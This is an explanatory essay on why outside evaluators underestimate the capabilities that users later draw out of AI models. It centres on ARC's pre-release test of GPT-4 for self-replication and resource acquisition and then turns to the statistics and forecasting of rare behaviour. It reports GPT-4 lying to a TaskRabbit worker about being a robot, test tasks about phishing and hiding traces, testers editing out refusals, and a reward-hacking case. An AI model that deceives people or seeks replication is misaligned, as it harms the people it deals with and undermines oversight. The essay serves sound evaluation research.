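# Why outside evaluators underestimate what users will get an AI model to do, and how large a safety margin that calls for

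## What did ARC test in GPT-4, and what is the argument?

A pre-release evaluation tests an AI model before the public can use it. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and some also bring in outside evaluators. These evaluators look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or running unsupervised on rented servers. They have a small staff, limited time and whatever access the developer grants. Once the model is out, millions of people may use it for as long as they like. The argument is that, because of this imbalance, pre-release tests will tend to understate what people eventually get a model to do, and safety rules based on test results should leave room for the difference.

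Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and earn the money to keep running. The argument developed around this case. (ARC is separate from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks.) ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

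### Basic terms

A *capability* is something a model can do when someone uses it well, whether or not it does so by default. If a model returns a broken program at first but a working one after the user pastes in the error message, it has the capability to write that program. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show a capability, and pasting in the error message is a simple example.

*Scaffolding* is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A language model by itself only produces text. If the text contains a command, a scaffold can run it on a computer and feed the output back to the model, which then writes its next command.

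*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on examples of a chosen task or behaviour. Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluation team, gave an example in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview in the magazine Asterisk. If testers notice that a model keeps writing that it cannot do a task when it can, they collect examples of the behaviour they want, train the model on those, and see whether it does better.

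A *capability threshold* is the level of capability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. ARC's candidate in 2023, as Barnes described it, was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself without human help if no human resisted. A *safety margin* is the distance between the measured capability and the level thought dangerous. If a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous once it can do a week of skilled work unaided, and adds safeguards as soon as tests show it can do a day's worth, the margin is the difference between a day and a week. The margin is meant to cover the *elicitation gap*, which is the difference between what a test got a model to do and what others could get it to do.

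### The test

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's safety document for the release, more than 50 outside experts tested the model in fields from chemistry to law. ARC's part was to test for power-seeking, in particular whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources without a human in charge.

GPT-4 by itself only generates text, so ARC put it inside a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing before acting, and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could make more money, set up more copies of itself, and make itself harder to shut down.

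*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer, detailed account of the mechanics, from a later and stricter round of testing by the same team. One of the scaffolds it describes was similar to the first one the team built for the early GPT-4. The scaffolding program sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes any reasoning, then an action to take. The program carries out the action, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck. The early model could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, so it helped to delegate subtasks to copies of the model, which began with fresh prompts and had room to work.

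The tasks that OpenAI listed give a sense of the ambition:

- run a phishing attack on a particular person;
- set up an open-source language model on a new server;
- make sensible high-level plans, including spotting the weak points in the model's own situation;
- hide its traces on the server it was using;
- hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to do simple things for it.

Barnes said ARC chose such tasks by thinking through the easiest path to an AI takeover and isolating its hardest steps. The team gave the model a step and watched how it failed. If they thought a slightly different tool would have let it succeed, they supplied the tool and tried again.

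GPT-4 could not use a web browser, and ARC had no time to build a tool that would let it. Software that makes websites readable without a screen didn't help because, as Barnes recalled in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), almost none of it could handle JavaScript, which most modern sites depend on. Instead, the model wrote instructions to describe the page, click a button or type into a field, and a researcher carried them out and reported back. Barnes justified this by arguing that other people were already building browsing tools, and that nobody should be reassured by a failure that a few months of engineering would fix. By the time of the June 2023 interview, OpenAI had plug-ins that let the model browse.

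The researchers also corrected errors by hand, which added some margin to the result. Sometimes they had the model produce several options and picked the most promising. They reminded it of instructions it had lost track of. They also fixed hallucinations in which the model wrote as if there were text in front of it that wasn't there. Barnes thought a little fine-tuning would fix this problem, and she told Filan that later models mostly don't have it. After each correction, the researchers looked at whether the run would now succeed or fail somewhere else.

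ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at autonomous replication, and OpenAI described the model as "probably not yet capable" of it. In the phishing task, according to Barnes, GPT-4 could write a fairly detailed plan for the campaign, but the plan read like a blog post warning potential victims. The model also took the steps in the wrong order, sending out the link before it had built the website.

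In the best-known part of the test, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle websites use to screen out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The exchange matters less than its fame suggests. Barnes told Filan that the team had been "messing around" and had not thought of it as demonstrating a capability. She also more or less confirmed his recollection that the researchers had hinted to the model that a TaskRabbit worker might be useful.

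### What ARC did not have

ARC could not fine-tune the model, and much of the hand-correction was a substitute for fine-tuning it would have preferred to do. Barnes also told Filan that testers who use a different text format from the one a model saw in training can get what looks like a much less capable model, and without fine-tuning access they may never discover the mistake. ARC had to assume that OpenAI had done a reasonable job and that no such mistake was hiding a lot of ability.

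ARC tested earlier versions of GPT-4 than the one the public got. When OpenAI released the model, it wrote that the final version had improvements "relevant to some of the factors that limited the earlier models", including a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and, in some cases, better problem-solving. It added that a "reliable judgement" of the released model's risky capabilities would require ARC to run experiments on the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

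The later round by Kinniment and colleagues met one of these two conditions. It included the released GPT-4, but the testers still did not fine-tune it. Its four agents attempted twelve tasks and could finish only the easiest, and the team judged them far from capable of autonomous replication. But the released version completed three more tasks than the early version, according to *ARC Evals new report*, the team's post announcing the work. Three tasks with one attempt at each is thin evidence, and training may not explain the whole gain, because the released version could also take in more text at a time. Still, OpenAI had done that training to make the model more helpful and less harmful, not to improve its ability to replicate, and the released version was apparently more capable at what ARC had tested.

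METR has since asked people not to say that it "audited" GPT-4, and in a note on its role it called the work an informal pilot. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release, and the team lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. So the case shows only how a first attempt by a few people went, under conditions they considered inadequate.

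### Unable or unwilling

A model that doesn't do a task may be unable to do it, or may be able to but refuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can take the form of a claim of inability. A tester who records "failed" in both cases confuses the two. A real inability lasts until someone improves the model or finds a better way to use it. Refusals, however, depend on the wording of the request and on training that someone with fine-tuning access can undo.

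Kinniment and colleagues separated refusal from inability by editing the agent's output. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, the human overseer replaced that sentence with one saying it would make a plan to accomplish the task, then let the model continue. This was usually enough, but in one phishing run they had to do it ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Even with the refusals removed, the agent researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of a university login page and got stuck in a loop while trying to sign up for web hosting. Those failures are evidence of inability, at least for that agent on that attempt.

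In her conversation with Filan, Barnes thought it plausible that GPT-4 had some vague disposition against alarming tasks that made its work slightly worse without producing a refusal that anyone could delete. She did not think the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, and she worried more about testers being "kind of dumb" in how they tried to elicit them.

### The early statements of the worry

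In an online discussion of the release, one reader of the system card was glad that ARC had tested the model but asked how many prompts it had tried. The same reader expected that the first self-replicating AI would have a malicious programmer behind it, who would prompt it carefully and repeatedly and supply the overall strategy. ARC tested what the model could do more or less alone, not what it could do with a programmer like that.

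In June 2023, Barnes herself told Asterisk that "we can't test very many prompts" compared with the number of things people will try after deployment. She was talking about reliability, specifically whether a model that seems friendly in every test might still cause enormous harm when given some rare prompt. If one prompt in ten million produces the bad behaviour, a few thousand trials will almost certainly miss it, but it will almost certainly occur somewhere in a few hundred million uses.

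Capability is a little different, because an ability that appears at random, once in a great many attempts, is mostly not very dangerous (Barnes told Filan this, with an exception for harm that is quick or hard to reverse). The main concern would be a method that reliably brings the ability out. A large number of users makes it more likely that someone will find such a method, and only one of them has to.

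In the 2023 interview, Barnes also said that ARC was being somewhat conservative in judging capabilities because it assumed that people would come up with "cleverer hacks" for getting more out of models. She added that capabilities might be very different in a year even if the labs did nothing, because outsiders were improving tools and scaffolding so fast. She hoped to give auditors a fixed budget for enhancing a model before they judged it, but saw that this would be a poor fit when capabilities kept changing. However, she also said that her team had not yet found tricks that improved the models much on the tasks it cared about.

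### The argument in steps

Nobody quoted above set the reasoning out in full. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A test shows only what the testers obtained from the model. A success proves a capability, while a failure leaves open that someone else would have succeeded.
2. Users are more numerous than testers, more varied in skill and purpose, and have more time.
3. Users share what works, so one person's discovery soon becomes available to many.
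4. Tools, scaffolding and the model itself change after the test.
5. So the capability that people eventually obtain will exceed the capability that the test measured.
6. So a capability threshold needs a safety margin: the developer should act while measured capability is still some way below the dangerous level.

The first premise is close to a truism, and ARC's team has always accepted it. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their results "do not upper-bound the risk" from a model. When a reader of their announcement got ChatGPT to count the dogs in a picture, a task on which they had recorded only failures, the team answered that doing better than their agents was almost certainly possible, since they had sampled just once. (Another outsider built his own agent and, in *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, reproduced results from the report, so new users do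 not always do better.)

For the second premise, the variety of requests probably matters more than the number of users. A million people typing the same ten requests would learn about as much as ten people. ARC's own history offers evidence for the third premise, because the testers' technique became public knowledge. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* acknowledges that the programmer who wrote Auto-GPT, an early and popular scaffold for GPT-4, said the system card's description of ARC's test had inspired him. The browser plug-ins and the three extra tasks bear on the fourth premise, and both changes came within months.

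The step to the fifth line is where one could get off. Call the set of methods that the testers tried E and the set that the public will try P. Measured capability is the best result over E, and eventual capability is the best result over P. If P contains everything in E, then the best result over P cannot be lower:

max over P ≥ max over E.

The arithmetic shows only "at least as high", but the argument needs "higher". Whether the extra methods in P turn up anything that matters is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models or tasks. P also may not include everything ARC tried. ARC had a researcher acting as a flawless browser and correcting the model's mistakes, which an ordinary user in March 2023 did not have, or at least not in a form that would run unattended. The fifth line is therefore best read as a claim about what usually happens. Barnes told Filan a year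 after GPT-4's release that the public's discoveries had been at the low end of what ARC had forecast.

The sixth line follows only if the gap is large enough to carry a model across the threshold, and the premises don't establish its size. For GPT-4 this hardly mattered. In the first test, the model still failed after researchers had corrected its mistakes. In the later round, researchers made no such corrections, and the tasks the agents failed were, in the team's judgement, considerably easier than replication. Even with a fair amount of undiscovered ability, the model would probably still have fallen short of the danger level. Kinniment and colleagues called it "highly unlikely" that casual users without fine-tuning access could come close. But if a model finished most of the twelve tasks, a modest elicitation gap could decide whether it was dangerous, and its developer would need to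 know the size of that gap before release.

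## Why does a failed test not show that a model lacks a capability?

A model lacks a capability only if every way of using the model fails. Nobody can try every prompt, tool and training method, so no number of failed tests can prove that the capability is missing, though a single success proves that the model has it.

Testers establish a *lower bound* on a model's capability when they see it reach some level of performance. An *upper bound* would be a level that the model cannot exceed however people use it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that current tests can establish lower bounds but not upper ones, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model.

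The main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. Some of its tasks involve buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. With the benchmark's original setup, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these flaws. Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Users can therefore do better than the test result through a better method or more attempts, and measuring the two effects requires different statistics.

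The lower bound set by a successful test has limits too. A success proves little if the grader made a mistake or a person did the hard part, and it applies only to the kind of task the model did. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a set of security questions predicts a similar score on more questions from that set, but the problems real attackers face don't come from a question set.

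### The tests of o1

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) called its dangerous-capability tests "a lower bound for potential risks" and said that other prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out more capability. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) objected that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound.

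METR was just as cautious in its contribution to the system card, which Mowshowitz also quotes. In a scaffold that METR had adapted to the model, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR did not consider this a good upper bound, because its first efforts to adapt the scaffold had already improved the results a lot, and it judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. METR also didn't know what tool format OpenAI had used in training. It had earlier found that o1-preview, a previous version, did no better than the best public model it had tested, but wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities.

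A member of METR's staff replied to Mowshowitz in a comment on the post that elicitation provides "existence proofs" and rarely, if ever, "completeness proofs". An argument that a model can't do something usually depends on the unstated premise that the testers tried as hard as anyone feasibly could after release. The commenter thought this premise was almost certainly false because a model gets much more use after release than before it.

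Mowshowitz had suggested that tool-format problems would be very easy to fix. The commenter was less alarmed than Mowshowitz about the spurious failures, and replied that METR defined "spurious" broadly and that a small amount of effort had fixed about half of such problems with previous models. At those rates, a little more work would fix about 35 of every 100 failures, as long as the repaired runs didn't then fail somewhere else. As with GPT-4, the team had also tested an earlier version of o1 than the one OpenAI released.

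The comment did say that testers could get a reasonable upper bound if they had some advantage over users, such as a model without refusal training. Barnett and Thiergart similarly accept that, for misuse by people, the testers' failure would be good evidence that attackers would fail too if the testers were better at elicitation than any attacker. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state, and anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be in much the same position as the testers. They don't extend this reasoning to an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

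The claim that tests can't give upper bounds is too strong if it covers every kind of bound. Tests could in principle support the claim that a certain group of people, with certain resources, won't get a model past a certain level, but not that nobody ever will.

### How much evidence a failure gives

How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on how likely the test was to bring out the capability if the model had it. Suppose a tester initially sees a 50% chance that a model can write a particular exploit, and suppose a model without the ability always fails. A failure lowers the tester's estimate to about 9% if the test would bring out the ability 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if the test would bring it out 20% of the time.

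*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to get harmful output from it. In one illustration, a skilled campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. The illustration compares this with a fixed list of prompts, where a dangerous model gives harmful output once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable one half as often. Testers would need about 4,400 results without harmful output to learn as much from the list. But a high success rate for the attack is not enough to make a test informative, because if the campaign would also have succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, its failure gives no evidence about which sort of model the testers had.

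These rates are made up for illustration, and in practice someone has to estimate them. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same procedure on a reference model that definitely has the capability and counting how often it succeeds. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The control would overstate how often the procedure reveals the capability in the model under test if that model recognised the test and held back.

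### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to do better than a tester is to try the same sort of thing more often. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of n attempts fail is

(1 − p)^n.

A tester who sees no successes can ask how high p could be before such a run became surprising. The usual convention is to set this expression equal to 5% and solve for p, which gives approximately

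p = 3/n.

If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of attempts.

If users make 10 million attempts, a success rate at the upper bound of 0.3% would give them 30,000 successes. The true rate may be much lower, but even at one in a million, users would get about ten successes on average, and the chance that they get none is about 1 in 22,000. A tester making 1,000 attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one success at that rate. The tester would need about three million attempts without a success to lower the 95% upper bound to one in a million.

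Kaur compared eight public test suites with this kind of requirement. A model that gave harmful output on one prompt in 100 would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the eight, so a clean result would be good evidence that the model's rate is lower than that. At one in 1,000, the chance of a clean result rises to 59%. Bringing it below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. At one in 100,000, even a test with 100,000 prompts would come out clean 37% of the time. Kaur concludes that clean results can certify that common harms are absent, but that for very rare ones developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

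Kaur also compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run that contains one harmful output, and finds that at a rate of 1% the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This doesn't contradict the idea that one success outweighs many failures, because the comparison is between a model with a harm rate of 1% and one with half that rate. The first model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and the second between two and three, so a run with only one is also evidence for the lower rate.

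Kaur treats whether a model can produce an output at all as a separate question. If a reproduced success has a 1% chance of being a false alarm, it multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. But if successes are rare compared with the number of attempts, a run with no successes barely changes those odds. For instance, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would fail all of 1,000 attempts 99.9% of the time, so 1,000 failures hardly distinguish it from a model that never succeeds.

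### The best attempt

GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% because someone built a better scaffold, which more attempts of the same kind would not have matched. We can model the effect of skill by assuming that people differ in how well they elicit capabilities, then estimating how good the best person in a group is likely to be.

If skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of 50 people will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million will be about 4.9 above. Making the group 20,000 times larger adds only about 2.6 standard deviations. Going from a million people to a billion would add about another 1.2.

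This slow growth depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail. For three shapes, the table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the best person is on average.

| How skill is distributed | Best of 50 | Best of a million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: everyone falls between a floor and a ceiling, all levels equally common | 1.66 | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| Normal | 2.25 | 4.86 | 2.6 |
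| Exponential: outstanding people are rare but less so than in a bell curve | 3.5 | 13.4 | 9.9 |

Fifty testers find nearly everything if the distribution of results has a hard ceiling, but they miss a great deal if it has an exponential tail. Some distributions have even heavier tails, and the best result can then keep multiplying as the group grows.

The calculation also treats the testers as a random sample of users, but professional testers are better than most people at drawing out a model's capabilities. Under the normal distribution, the best of 50 testers would match the best of a million users if the average tester were 2.6 standard deviations above the average user, or better than about 99.5% of users. That is a high bar, but a specialist team could plausibly meet it. Most users also aren't trying to get dangerous capabilities out of a model. If only one in a thousand makes a serious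 attempt, the relevant group is a thousand people instead of a million, and the gap between the best of them and the best of 50 ordinary people falls from 2.6 standard deviations to 1.

The arithmetic leaves out how much elicitation skill improves results. If each standard deviation of skill doubles the length of the tasks a model can do, a gap of 2.6 standard deviations means tasks about six times as long. If each adds only 5%, the gap hardly matters.

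### What the calculations leave out

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and in practice they are correlated. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which the effective number of attempts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a test with 1,000 prompts contains about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. (Kaur warns that putting this corrected number into the formula is only a rough guide.) An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has in Kaur's accounting made one attempt, since the messages all follow one line of attack.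 The same correction applies to the public, because users copy each other's prompts. Correlation therefore weakens the tester's evidence but also reduces the public's advantage.

The repeated-attempt argument also needs a success rate above zero. If the rate is zero, ten million attempts will all fail. A language model that samples its words at random has some chance of producing almost any text, including a working program far beyond its normal ability. But that chance may be so small that no realistic number of users would make a difference. A capability therefore shouldn't be defined as anything a model has a non-zero chance of producing, because a program that typed random letters would then count as able to do everything.

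A user also has to recognise a success to use it. An attacker trying to get into a computer can see at once whether an attempt worked, so ten successes in ten million attempts may be worth having. Telling a right chemical procedure from a wrong one, however, may take a laboratory and an expert. Without them, a user who picks at random from ten million answers, ten of them right, has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a right one.

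Checking matters even more in long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If the user can check each step and repeat it until it works, finishing the task takes about twenty tries at individual steps. So a model that is unreliable on its own may be useful to a person who can judge its work. This only holds if a failed step does no lasting damage. A clumsy phishing email, for example, might alert the target.

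Finally, users can share methods that work. If a user finds a prompt or scaffold that works half the time, everyone who learns of it will have the same success rate. If a user instead gets a good answer by chance, others who type the same prompt will probably get a bad one, although the answer itself may be worth copying, as with a working exploit. Suppose one serious attempt in a million discovers a method that works half the time, and people make 100,000 serious attempts a day. The first discovery would take about ten days on average. After that, users can start from the discovery, so the one-in-a-million rate no longer describes what they can do.

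### Forecasts from small samples

Two groups of researchers have tried to predict what a model will do in wide use from a much smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a prompt that fails once may still succeed on another try. If the model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a refusal. A tester can measure that small chance, which the paper calls the prompt's *elicitation probability*, by sampling the same prompt many times or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

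They then look at how Q(n), the highest of these probabilities expected among n prompts, grows with n. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under certain conditions −log Q(n) falls by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a third. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about one time in 460, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester whose 1,000 prompts all appeared to fail could therefore predict that a larger set would include a usable one.

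The main experiment tested requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers fitted their line to the ten highest probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting for 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900. Some misses were large, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50.

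Jones and colleagues compared their method with one that assumes a transformed version of the probabilities follows a normal distribution. That method underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, against 34% for theirs, which in effect assumes an exponential tail on the same scale. This is some evidence that assuming a normal distribution can lead evaluators to underestimate the best attempt. But a single model wrote all the prompts, and the tail may be different for prompts written by people.

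In most of these tests the researchers measured the probability of one specific answer, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku they sampled full replies to 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. None of the experiments predicted behaviour at more than about a thousand times the sample size, and deployment can be much larger. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing what fails.

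Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real conversations instead. The OpenAI researchers cut off a user's conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies serves as the forecast for after release. The researchers later grade real traffic in the same way to check the forecast.

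They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use, and fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Where the real rate had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. (Those figures cover only the categories for which both methods gave a prediction. Across all the categories the simulation was right 84% of the time.)

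On average, the forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates were no better than assuming that each rate would stay at the previous model's level. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to get a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools available to the model. They think better engineering could remove much of this error.

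Even a sample this large can miss rare events. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, or one in 33,000. Misbehaviour ten times rarer would still happen about 300 times in 100 million conversations. They recommend keeping the traditional tests for rare, severe cases.

Both projects predict how often a model will behave in some way, rather than the most it can do. An elicitation probability partly measures willingness. If a model can explain how to make chlorine gas but usually refuses, the developer learns from the forecast how often the refusal will fail. Jones and colleagues do predict a maximum, but only over more prompts of the same kind. Williams and colleagues reuse messages that people wrote to an older model, before anyone had learned how to use the new one. Neither method accounts for a technique that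 is absent from the sample. A developer could have repeated CyberSecEval 2's original test on GPT-4 Turbo many thousands of times and forecast its performance in that setup very accurately, without learning that a different scaffold would raise its score to 71%.

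## What did users find in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that testers had not?

Within weeks of getting access to GPT-3, users found a way of prompting that greatly improved its arithmetic, and researchers took another year and a half to publish the method. Users of GPT-4 found less than ARC had expected. Most of GPT-4's later improvement seems to have come from OpenAI, which kept training the model.

Davidson (2023) uses the term *post-training enhancements* for techniques that improve a model after its developer first builds it. Examples include teaching the model to browse the web, asking it to think step by step, fine-tuning it on data for a particular task, and running it as an agent in a program such as Auto-GPT. People tried all of these on GPT-3 or GPT-4, so we can ask roughly how much each one added and who came up with it.

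### Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, it reported that the model got most multiplication problems wrong. According to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, early users found a way to improve its answers that July, some through OpenAI's programming interface and others through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. They set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through a problem one step at a time, and the model could then solve problems it had been failing.

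Writing out the steps works because a language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. The model can use the result of each step in the next, whereas a model that has to answer immediately must do the whole calculation at once.

*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a forum post by an early AI Dungeon user, describes the work it took to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. After getting the model to suggest a method, the user ran one copy to pick out the first number on the list and another to keep the running total. This worked, apart from mistakes on large sums, but finding the right prompts was so hard that the user almost gave up several times. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a much less useful answer. Another commenter warned that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be ones where a person had quietly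 done much of the thinking.

Early users also found abilities unrelated to arithmetic. Gwern reports in *GPT-3* that Sharif Shameem got the model to write code for a web page from a plain description of its buttons.

Academic researchers reached step-by-step prompting later. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave models a few solved problems with the working written out. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported that the examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it for a final answer.

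Kojima and colleagues' best-known result is on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. In one problem, children eat free, and the model must use the price of an adult's meal to calculate the bill for a group of 15 that includes 8 children. The added sentence raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%, but OpenAI had trained that model further to follow instructions. They also tested the original GPT-3, so the effect of the prompt can be compared with the effect of the later training.

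| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
| Eight solved examples with the working | 44.3% | 93.0% |

Adding the sentence raised the original model's score by about 16 percentage points, and switching to the newer model without the sentence raised it by about 14. Doing both raised it by 75. The famous result therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's training as well as on the prompt. OpenAI published little about how it trained the two models, so they may differ in other ways. Still, the left-hand column alone shows a large elicitation gap. A tester who gave the original GPT-3 eight solved examples would have recorded a score of 8%, but including the working in those examples would have raised it to 44%.

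More attempts of the usual kind would not have closed this gap. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that encouraged the model to reason, and all of them raised accuracy to at least 45%. Seven others, such as "Abrakadabra!" and "Don't think. Just feel.", left it close to 17.7% or below. A tester who thought of asking for reasoning could have used almost any wording, but without that idea could have tried thousands of prompts without improving the result. Experience with earlier models might not have helped either, because the sentence did almost nothing for GPT-2 or the smaller versions of GPT-3.

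The gains were also uneven. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell slightly. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several pieces of background knowledge, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but only because the baseline was poor. When the researchers changed how they asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it.

GPT-3 is good evidence that outsiders can find an important ability that the developer's own measurements missed. It is less direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the missed ability was school arithmetic and tests like ARC's did not yet exist. A few early users found it, some while playing a game, which suggests that their unusual ways of using the model mattered more than their number.

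The claim that users quickly share what works also needs qualifying. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, according to Gwern, but other groups kept rediscovering it, and 18 months passed between the first discovery and the paper by Wei and colleagues. An evaluator who read only the academic literature would have missed it for those 18 months.

### Auto-GPT, plug-ins and fine-tuning

The public was running GPT-4 as an agent less than three weeks after OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI announced plug-ins on 23 March, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March, and another agent, BabyAGI, followed on 2 April.

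Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in the kind of loop that ARC had already tested, and Kinniment and colleagues list it as a variant of the design they used for their own agents. It made this kind of loop more convenient and available to anyone who could install it, but there is no sign that it gave GPT-4 an ability ARC had missed.

The published description of ARC's test had inspired Richards, though ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, because LangChain, a toolkit for building such programs, had been developed earlier and independently. The team still took seriously the risk of helping others build such agents. It left the full transcripts of its 2023 agent runs and its more detailed notes on the agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its report because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, even though its best guess was that publishing more would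 have reduced risk overall.

In the discussion around the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a critic argues that evaluators such as METR face a dilemma. If they fail to bring out a model's relevant capabilities, they create false confidence, but if they succeed publicly, they help everyone else do the same. Withholding the method reduces the second problem but makes the work harder for outsiders to check.

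Plug-ins and browsing tools also mostly added convenience, since a researcher had already acted as the model's browser in ARC's test. The first real tools were probably worse than the researcher. In later tests by Kinniment and colleagues, the agents used a text-based browser adapted from an open-source project, and four of the 48 runs failed with the agent stuck in a loop while browsing. However, the GPT-4 versions in those tests did not support OpenAI's plug-ins, and the team thought versions that did might make more capable agents.

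ARC could not fine-tune the model and could only imitate fine-tuning by correcting the model's mistakes by hand. OpenAI later offered fine-tuning through its programming interface, giving outsiders a method that could in principle bring out new abilities. But users could only train a model on examples of good output, not with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's service also probably adjusted only a small part of the model.

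By this time, testers already knew about step-by-step reasoning. ARC's loop had GPT-4 reason in writing before it acted, and *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey, notes that adding "Think step by step" improves GPT-4's results less than those of earlier models. Developers then began training models specially to reason, building in what had been a user's trick in 2020. Those models were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

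### METR's experiment

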